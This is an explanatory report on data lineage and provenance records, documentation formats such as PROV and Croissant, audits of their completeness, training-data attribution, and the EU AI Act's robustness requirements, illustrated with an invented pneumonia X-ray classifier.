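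Different sensors do not help when the car detects an object but misunderstands it. Cruise's cars also had lidar and radar. Waymo's cars had cameras, lidar and radar, and still drove into the freeway construction zones described earlier. For planned closures, the highway authority's list of roadworks would probably be a more useful second source than another lidar, because it does not depend on interpreting the scene.

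## What do records of data lineage contain, and do they improve robustness?

A record of data lineage lists the sources of a dataset and the steps that turned them into a trained model. Such records can help people find the gaps, duplicates and labelling mistakes that make a model fail on new data, but there is little direct evidence that keeping them makes systems more robust. The records also matter for redundancy. For example, a hospital that wants a second classifier trained on different images first has to find out which images each supplier used.

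### Provenance and lineage

Data provenance is where data came from, including who collected them, when, how and on what terms. Data lineage is the series of steps that turned source data into a dataset and then a model. For an X-ray, provenance includes the hospital, the machine and the date, while lineage includes resizing the image, labelling it and placing it in a training set.

Many writers use one word for both data lineage and provenance. W3C (2012), the main standards body for the web, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". This definition includes lineage.

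That definition comes from PROV, W3C's model for writing such records. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a model. An activity, such as labelling or training, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. If someone corrects a dataset, the corrected version is a new entity linked to the old one, so statements about the old version remain true.

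In one example, a blogger spots a likely error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The record links the chart to a table of totals by region, and the table to a government dataset. It also names Derek, who made both the table and the chart for a chart company. The blogger can use the record to check whether the error was already in the government's figures or arose when Derek made the table or the chart.

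### A lineage record for the pneumonia classifier

The invented company's record might look like this. The three hospitals sent 126,000 files, and the company kept 120,000.

| Activity | Used | Produced | Agent and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Hospital A's archive | 58,000 images | Hospital A, January 2024. X-rays from 2021–2023, two machines of make P, radiology department only |
| Export | Hospital B's archive | 44,000 images | Hospital B, January 2024. X-rays from 2021–2023, makes P and Q, radiology department only |
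| Export | Hospital C's archive | 24,000 images | Hospital C, February 2024. X-rays from 2022–2023, make Q, radiology department only |
| Merge and exclude | The three exports | Images v1.0, 120,000 files, hash 7c1e… | Data engineer, March 2024. Excluded 3,100 exact duplicates, 1,600 images of under-18s and 1,300 unreadable files |
| Label | Images v1.0 | Labelled images v1.1, hash e04b… | Rule 1, for 45,000 X-rays from before July 2022: pneumonia if the hospital's report mentions it. Rule 2, for the other 75,000: two radiologists decide, and a third settles disagreements |
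| Split | Labelled images v1.1 | 96,000 for training, 12,000 for choosing a version, 12,000 for testing | Splitting program, April 2024. Random, by image |
| Train | The first two parts of the split | Classifier 1.0, hash 52fa… | Data engineer, May 2024. Training run 7, with its code and settings |

In simplified PROV notation, the last row includes these statements:

used(training run 7, training images v1.1)

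wasGeneratedBy(classifier 1.0, training run 7)

wasAssociatedWith(training run 7, data engineer)

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone who has the images can check whether they are the version in the record.

Unlike the test score, the record shows that all three hospitals exported images only from their radiology departments. The machines there are fixed, so the classifier's data included no X-rays from portable machines. The record also shows that the company split the data by image rather than by patient. X-rays of the same person may therefore be in both the training and test sets, which could make the test too easy.

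The record can help only with factors that someone wrote down, and it has no column for how ill the patients were or whether they could sit up.

### Datasheets, Croissant and bills of materials

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for the creators of a dataset to answer. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Because the answers are in prose, a datasheet can include details that no standard form would ask for, such as a fault that put one hospital's machine out of use for a month. However, prose is harder than a standard form for a program to search or check.

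Croissant is a format for describing a dataset in a small accompanying text file, which machine learning software can read and use to load the data. *Croissant* (2024) describes the format as building on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The format covers the dataset as a whole, its files, how the records fit together and what each part means for machine learning, such as which column is the label. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends the format to topics that datasheets usually handle in prose.

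Version 1.1 of the Croissant format added lineage, using PROV. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), a record can give the origin of a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single label. A valid Croissant file must include a name, a licence and a creator, among other things, but lineage and hashes are optional.

Version numbers can also mislead when a dataset grows continuously. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind Croissant, advises against changing the version when new data arrive in the same structure. Two models trained six months apart on "version 2.0" may have learned from different data, so a developer also has to record the date range of the data used.

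A bill of materials for AI is an inventory of what went into a model or product. It extends the component lists that software companies keep to find every product affected by a faulty component. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes it as covering models, datasets, licences, software and links to documentation.

| Format | Main contents | Can a program read it? | Lineage |
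|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, collection, cleaning, suitable uses | Only by interpreting prose | As much as the creators describe |
| Croissant | Files, structure, labels, splits, versions | Yes | Optional, down to a single label |
| Bill of materials for AI | Models, datasets, licences, software | Yes | Usually names of components, with few steps |

The formats complement each other. For example, a hospital could use a bill of materials to find out which dataset a product relies on, then use Croissant metadata or a datasheet to find out which machines took the images.

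An organisation can also keep lineage records without adopting any of these formats. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, recommends a "data provenance record". This record is meant to help an organisation judge the quality of data from their origin and later changes, trace possible errors, update the data and attribute data to their sources. In the guide, backward lineage traces data from their final use to their source, forward lineage traces them from source to final use, and end-to-end lineage combines the two.

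One of its examples is Suade Labs, a company whose software helps banks produce reports for regulators. Suade tags its datasets so that staff can trace an inconsistency to the original source, and it stores a list of the datasets used for each model.

### How records could prevent or repair failures

A buyer can compare the conditions in a record with its own. At the fourth hospital, half of the pneumonia cases are X-rayed on a portable machine, while the record lists no portable images among 120,000. The hospital could have discovered this mismatch before buying the classifier, without labelling any X-rays. It could not have told from the mismatch alone how many of those cases the classifier would miss, but it would have had a good reason to test the classifier on portable images first.

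A record can also expose a likely shortcut before training starts. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, counting diagnoses by source would have shown that the disease was far more common in one institution's images than in the other's.

Many early models for COVID-19 had a similar problem. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews 61 of the 2,212 papers found in a search for models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images or predict its course. None of the models reviewed was fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same collection of pneumonia images for comparison, often without mentioning that all the patients in it were between one and five years old. A model that compares adults with COVID-19 to small children with pneumonia can score well just by recognising children.

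Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment that tested for this kind of clue by removing the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of 0.92 to above 0.99. It could also "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

Lineage records can also reveal duplicates. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and republished under a new name. One combined several datasets, one of which already contained another. In one of the 61 papers, the researchers reported testing their model on an external dataset that in fact included both of the datasets they had trained it on.

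Copies of training images in a test set can inflate the test score. Suppose that 200 of the invented company's 1,200 test images of pneumonia were copies of training images, and that the classifier got all 200 right. It caught 1,080 cases in total, including 880 of the 1,000 new ones, so its sensitivity on new images was 88%, not 90%. Comparing hashes would find exact copies, but not images that someone had resized or compressed, as had happened to most of the public COVID-19 images. To find those, the company would have to compare the pictures themselves or trace them to the original patients.

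When a system fails in use, backward lineage helps narrow the search for the cause. Suppose the company suspects its labels, and radiologists recheck 300 training images labelled under each rule. They find 24 mistakes under rule 1 and 6 under rule 2. The company can then relabel the 45,000 rule 1 images, which date from before July 2022, and leave the other 75,000 alone.

Forward lineage works in the opposite direction, from a fault to whatever else it may have affected. If Hospital B discovers that one of its machines exported images with the wrong contrast for three months, the company can list every dataset and model that used them. It still has to test those models to find out whether the fault did any harm. Some may need retraining, while others may have learned from too few of the images to be affected.

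### Data cascades

Interviews with developers suggest that missing records cause losses. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who built AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. The paper calls a problem in the data a "data cascade" when it causes further problems, often much later. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% two or more in a project.

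Poor documentation caused cascades for 21% of them, or 11 people. A robotics developer lost four months of medical data because details about the data were missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding the context. A clean energy developer had to guess what the timestamps on power plant data meant, and the plant's times turned out not to match the satellite's. A team collecting data in a Nordic ocean, however, had taken detailed field notes. When a fault appeared later, the team was able to save a large part of the dataset because the notes recorded when the staff had stopped for lunch.

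Poor documentation was the least common of the four main causes. The most common, affecting 55%, was the physical world changing or interfering with equipment. Wind moved cameras, for example, and dust settled on lenses. A record of a camera's original angle might help someone work out why a traffic model had stopped working, but it would not prevent the camera from moving.

### How complete are real records?

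Most public records omit much of what a buyer would need. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%. Such errors show how easily information about a dataset gets lost as people copy and repackage it, though a wrong licence doesn't make a model less accurate.

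Later audits cover more kinds of information. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, examined 602 papers that introduce datasets and looked for the information that belongs in 30 Croissant fields. On average, a paper contained 19 of the 30. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the dates of data collection. Without those dates, a user cannot tell how old the data are or plan a test on later data. A language model filled in the fields for 500 of the papers without human review, so the averages are approximate.

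Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69.

| Information | Share of bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
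| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had text in the description field, but it was almost always a placeholder. Some of the gaps probably come from the software that generated the bills. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 bills, even though many model pages on the site describe intended uses. The figures therefore measure how much this tool can collect automatically, which is less than the developers have published.

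Medical images often come with little information about who labelled them. Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, scored four well-known public datasets on whether they identify the annotator, the annotator's qualifications, the tool, the date and any review. The datasets averaged 8% of the available points. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, scored zero, but software extracted its labels from radiologists' reports, so some of these criteria hardly apply. Muthu and Shalen are also promoting their own format, and their full list of 22 requirements includes a marker file of the kind it uses. The datasets' overall scores of 20% to 39% therefore partly measure how closely older datasets match a new standard.

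Other audits have found gaps in the later steps too. *AI Data Development* (2025) found little documentation of how the creators had prepared a dataset on criminal reoffending, and inadequate documentation for a well-known set of face photographs. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 96.5% of 50,461 published test results for AI models lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, most often the maximum length of the model's answers. A buyer who finds different scores for the same model may be unable to tell whether the data or the settings differed.

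### Is there direct evidence that records improve robustness?

The strongest evidence would come from a randomized experiment. For example, researchers could give 40 teams the same X-rays, give full lineage records to a random half of the teams, and test all 40 classifiers at hospitals whose data no team had seen. Neither Roberts and colleagues nor Sambasivan and colleagues made such a comparison. They showed that poor information about data can lead to failures, so better records would plausibly prevent some of them, but they didn't measure how many.

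Thorough documentation does not guarantee a sound study, as the COVID-19 review shows. Roberts and colleagues excluded papers that did not document their methods adequately, yet none of the models in the remaining 61 papers was fit for clinical use. Many of the studies had too few patients, and 47 of the papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. The screening, however, concerned methods more than the origin of the data.

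Comparing well-documented models with poorly documented ones would not show whether documentation improves robustness. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that more popular models and datasets tend to have fuller documentation. If well-documented models were also more robust, this could be because large, experienced teams both write better documentation and build better models.

The evidence about particular uses of the information in a record is somewhat better. Group DRO and IRM both require knowing which group or environment each example came from, but neither beat ordinary training on average in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did make their classifier more robust with a few pictures chosen to break a shortcut, and a developer can choose such pictures only by knowing what is in them. In both cases, the effect on robustness depended on how the developers used the information.

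The useful step for the invented company would be to collect portable X-rays after noticing from the record that it had none. Filing the record away unread would not improve the classifier.

### Web pages, synthetic data and trade secrets

The pneumonia dataset has three sources, while the training data of a large language model may come from billions of web pages. MLCommons (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has adopted Croissant 1.1. A record for such data can include each page's address, the date of the copy and the programs that filtered the text. It usually can't include who first wrote the text or whether a model generated it, which a developer would need to know to guard against model collapse.

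Even a complete list of web addresses would not easily show what the data cover. A developer who wants to know how much of the text is about medicine could have people check a random sample of 1,000 pages. If 20 are medical, the share is about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. Estimating the share of a far rarer subject would require a much larger sample.

Data from outside suppliers poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. PDPC notes that a trusted third party may have mixed data from several sources, which makes the data's origin hard to establish. It advises organisations to assess the risk of using such data.

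A lineage record for synthetic data should identify the model that generated the data, its version, its instructions and any filtering. It should also state which real-world features the creators checked. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) audits a set of computer-generated descriptions of Korean people. It recommends that a dataset's documentation state separately which individual statistics the creators copied and which combinations of characteristics they did not check.

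Suppose half of a country's adults are over 50 and a tenth are students. A program that generates synthetic adults by drawing age and occupation independently will match both figures, but 5% of those adults will be students over 50. If nearly all real students are young, a model trained on these data will learn a pattern that does not exist, even though every statistic in the documentation is correct.

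Companies often keep their training data secret to protect their investment or avoid lawsuits. This makes contamination hard to rule out, because customers cannot check whether a test's questions were in the training data. An independent auditor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement. A hospital could also compute hashes of its test images and ask the supplier to compare them with hashes of its training images, so neither side has to share the images themselves. This would find only exact copies, and the hospital would have to trust the supplier's answer.

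### Wrong records and the cost of upkeep

A wrong record can be worse than none if it stops people from checking. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of an archive of time-series data, guards against this by stating whether each entry rests on a source document, a calculation on the data or the auditor's own inference. The auditor enters "unknown" when the sources do not contain an answer, and the audit counts a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect.

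The same rule would be useful for records that language models draft. Arda and colleagues had people check entries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the original papers, and 16.6% of the ratings found an entry partly or wholly wrong. At that rate, a record with 30 fields would contain about five faulty entries. That model is no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may do better. Some of the disagreement also came from the form's wording. Reviewers could not agree on who a dataset's "publisher" was, because the word could mean the website that hosts it, the conference that published the paper or the creators' employer.

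Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but not that the record was correct when it was signed. If a radiologist labelled a healthy lung as pneumonia, the signed record will still contain the mistake.

Keeping records by hand takes a lot of work. According to Arda and colleagues, users created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but hosting sites can generate much of that metadata automatically from the files. Software can log hashes, dates and file counts with almost no human effort, but only a person can explain why the company excluded 1,300 images as unreadable, or record that most of them came from patients who could not hold still.

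The people who would supply such details often gain nothing from doing so. One founder told Sambasivan and colleagues about a community health worker in India who had lost the motivation to collect good data because the job paid 3,000 rupees a month regardless of quality. PDPC accepts that full traceability takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only for some features of a system. For the pneumonia classifier, the company could reasonably keep detailed records of machines, patients and labels, and much briefer records of the software that displays the results.

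### Tracing an answer to training examples

A lineage record connects a model to all of its training data, but it does not identify which examples influenced a particular answer. Training-data attribution is an attempt to identify them by estimating how the answer would have changed if the developer had trained the model without a given example.

To answer exactly, the company would have to retrain its classifier 96,000 times, leaving out one image each time. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, give an estimate from a single trained model. If z is one of n training examples and t is a new case, removing z changes the model's error on t by about

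(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes as the model's internal numbers change, ∇L(t) does the same for t, and H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the trained model. If the result is positive, z helped the model with t, so removing z would increase the error on t.

The estimate works well in simple cases. Suppose a model predicts the average of 100 numbers, which is 50, and somebody removes a value of 80. The estimated fall in the prediction is 0.30, and the true fall is 0.303. But if 30 of the numbers are 80 and somebody removes them all, the separate estimates add up to a fall of 9, while the true fall is 12.9.

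Influence is much harder to estimate for large networks, because H is too big to calculate exactly and retraining from different random starting numbers can change a model's answer even with the same data. Researchers test the estimates by removing groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom wrote that existing methods' estimates for large models often correlated only weakly with the true effects. Their own method, MAGIC, was close to the best possible accuracy in their tests, but it has to work back through the whole training run, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

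A simpler approach for language models is to search the training text for passages that match an answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open models. The matches are exact, but a match does not prove the passage caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same words without it. The search also requires access to the training data.

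Attribution is most useful when combined with lineage. Suppose the company estimates which 100 training images did most to cause the classifier's mistakes, and 60 of them come from Hospital C, which supplied only about a fifth of the training set. The company can then use the lineage record to find specific things to check, such as Hospital C's make of machine. The estimates for individual images can be rather inaccurate and still identify the right hospital, as long as their errors do not favour one source. To confirm that Hospital C's images contribute to the mistakes, the company would retrain the classifier without them and test it again.

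However, attribution can rank only examples in the training set, so it could not have revealed that portable X-rays were missing. A reader could have inferred this from the words "radiology department only" in the lineage record.

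## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be robust, but neither the Act nor any finished European standard specifies how robust. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring and policing. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The invented pneumonia classifier is in the second group because software that helps diagnose patients is a medical device.

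### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15(1), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life cycle. Good test results before sale are not enough if performance later falls sharply. But the Act sets no number or test for "appropriate". Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

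Under paragraph 3, the provider (usually the developer) must declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and how it measured it. Article 13 extends this to robustness and to foreseeable circumstances that could lower performance, but the provider still chooses the measure.

Paragraph 4 is the most relevant to distribution shift. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. It also requires both technical measures and organisational ones, such as a hospital rule that a radiologist reads every image with no recorded age.

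The same paragraph allows providers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy is therefore optional. This is sensible because a backup does not always help, but it also means a provider might comply without one.

The end of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In its guide to robustness under the Act, AESIA counts planned updates from newly collected data as continued learning. On that reading, the clause covers the hypothetical intensive care model whose developers retrained it on records that its own predictions had shaped. It does not cover a model that stays fixed, although the radiotherapy example showed that a fixed model can also make its predictions come true.

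Paragraph 5 concerns deliberate attacks.

Recital 75 of the Act suggests mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals explain the Act's purpose but create no duties of their own. AESIA concludes that a system has to be ready for a controlled stop whenever nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness. Stopping is not always safe, as when Waymo's taxis blocked traffic in San Francisco by standing still.

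### Data, documents, logs and monitoring

Article 10 may do more than Article 15 to prevent losses from shift. It requires providers to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data and to look for gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. An assessor could have objected to the lack of portable X-rays in the invented company's data before any hospital bought the product. The 2026 amendment left these quality criteria in place.

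Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. This is close to a lineage record, but it goes to authorities and assessors. A deployer such as a hospital receives the instructions for use, which have to describe the training data only where appropriate. Small companies could already document their systems in a simplified form, which assessors have to accept, and the European Parliament and Council extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

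Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system is working. Providers and users have to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a slow decline in performance. The fourth hospital might need six or seven months to confirm a small fall in sensitivity, and by then it could lawfully have deleted the logs from when the fall began.

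Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plan, but since the amendment it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary one. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### The new timetable

Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment, probably because adoption took several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation's title and signature carry the date 8 July. The Official Journal, where EU laws appear, published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

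| Systems | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | Matching rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through their own laws | Through their own laws |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

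Systems already on the market are also exempt until their design changes significantly. If the invented company sells its first copy of the classifier in May 2028, it can keep selling the same design after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption is poorly suited to distribution shift. It lasts as long as the design stays the same, but a model with an unchanged design can still get worse when its surroundings change. The exemption could also discourage a company from retraining an outdated model, if the retraining might count as a significant change. The ordinary rules for medical devices would still apply to the classifier.

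### The missing robustness standard

Companies are supposed to learn what "appropriate" means from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following them is voluntary. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system that complies with a standard listed in the Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas and listed accuracy and robustness separately.

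By early December 2026, only one of the ten standards was in place. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, controls and documents its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice missing portable X-rays, but the standard does not set how well a classifier must read them.

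The robustness standard is further from completion than readers might assume from its old number. In December 2025, AESIA expected it to be prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed that draft under the title "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the German standards body, now shows robustness as Part 5 of the same series, a project that began on 4 August 2026. Accuracy became Part 4 on the same day. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, although its abstract describes a document about transparency, so a company could easily order the wrong draft.

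The standards bodies accepted the Commission's request in May 2023 and published the quality-management standard 38 months later. If Part 5 also takes 38 months from its start, it will appear around October 2029, after both deadlines. It will probably be quicker, since its writers can reuse earlier work, but providers may well have to prepare without it.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series already covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). It is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. Part 2 covers formal verification. Part 3, on statistical testing, was still a draft in February 2026.

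ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 would have developers list the disturbances they expect, then set and justify a threshold for each part of the domain. They would then test the system against the disturbances, separately and in meaningful combinations, and repeat the tests on fresh data once the system is in use. A model that keeps learning would have to pass the tests on both old and new data.

The draft also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For software that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. Testing on Austrian speakers shows users what would happen in Austria, but does not make the product suitable for use there. The developer still chooses the thresholds.

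### Should a standard name the tests?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards give providers so much discretion that they can choose tests arbitrarily and comply only superficially. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. One tested a kidney cancer model against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Each test is reasonable for its purpose and fits a general duty to "assess robustness", but neither would reveal the weakness that the other is designed to find.

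The hypothetical company, for example, could pass at the fourth hospital by choosing accuracy as its measure, which would hide the extra missed cases. A medical device has an outside assessor who might object. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor, so most other providers will assess themselves.

Tamponi and colleagues report that *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for a few requirements that apply across sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain. They also suit a company that sells similar software to hospitals and factories. A detailed list of tests can go out of date, and developers can train systems to pass it, as they could with the robot benchmark described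 earlier.

According to the brief, general requirements should also be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible and point out that the Commission, in its formal request, asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant. They propose three layers: general standards for principles and vocabulary, standards for each field that list its likely disturbances, and a public collection of tests that providers can add to. The new accuracy part does not follow this proposal, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector".

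Tamponi and colleagues have the better argument about which changes to test, because a bank can't use a list of X-ray machines. But only one standard has been finished in three years, so a full set for every field looks unrealistic. A general standard could instead require each provider to publish its measure, its tolerance and the range of changes it tested, so that buyers could judge those choices themselves.

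AESIA's non-binding guide advises providers to set goals and measures, plan the experiments, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and then decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, they revise whatever fell short. The guide also asks providers to give users dashboards that track robustness, and asks users to train their staff to notice a decline. If a provider can no longer keep a documented guarantee, it has to correct the documents and notify its users.

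In one of the guide's examples, the provider of a system that detects false reports takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random and checks how much the system's answers change. This test would expose a system that depends on a few keywords, but it would not show how the system copes with a new type of crime or another region's vocabulary, because the differences between real reports are not random word changes. AESIA warns that such results hold only for inputs close to the examples tested.

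### Rules outside the AI Act's model

NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations document how far a system's performance holds outside the conditions in which it was developed, and show that the system can fail safely when operated beyond its knowledge limits. Companies don't have to pass a test, but a customer can write these points into a contract.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to a model before the developer makes them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The developer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The invented company could plan to add portable X-rays to its training data and release the new version only if it catches at least 85%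 of portable cases and loses no more than one percentage point on fixed machines. If the FDA approved the plan, the company would not need a new application for that update.

Such a plan suits a shift that the company can foresee. It would have been little help with COVID-19 in 2020, when nobody could have described the necessary change in advance. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

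A rule can be more specific when it covers a single task, as some rules for cars do. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, and EU vehicle law is to incorporate matching requirements later. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. When such a system reaches its limits, it has to ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car has to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Article 15 of the AI Act could not set such a figure, because it also applies to systems such as hiring tools, for which a ten-second limit would be meaningless. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls such as Waymo's.

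The 2026 amendment also lets EU countries allow tests of AI in vehicles under real-world conditions, if the provider and the authorities agree on a plan. The tests are meant to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15.

Other laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Act has required one for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers use the Commission's template to list the main datasets and, for text and images collected from the web, the largest sources by domain name. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to summarize the datasets' sources, the period of collection, any cleaning and any use of synthetic data.

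Both laws require only summaries, which cannot show whether a particular test question was in the training data or who assigned a particular label. Neither law covers the pneumonia classifier, because it is not a general-purpose model and does not generate content. The fourth hospital would therefore have to ask for the classifier's lineage record in the purchase contract.
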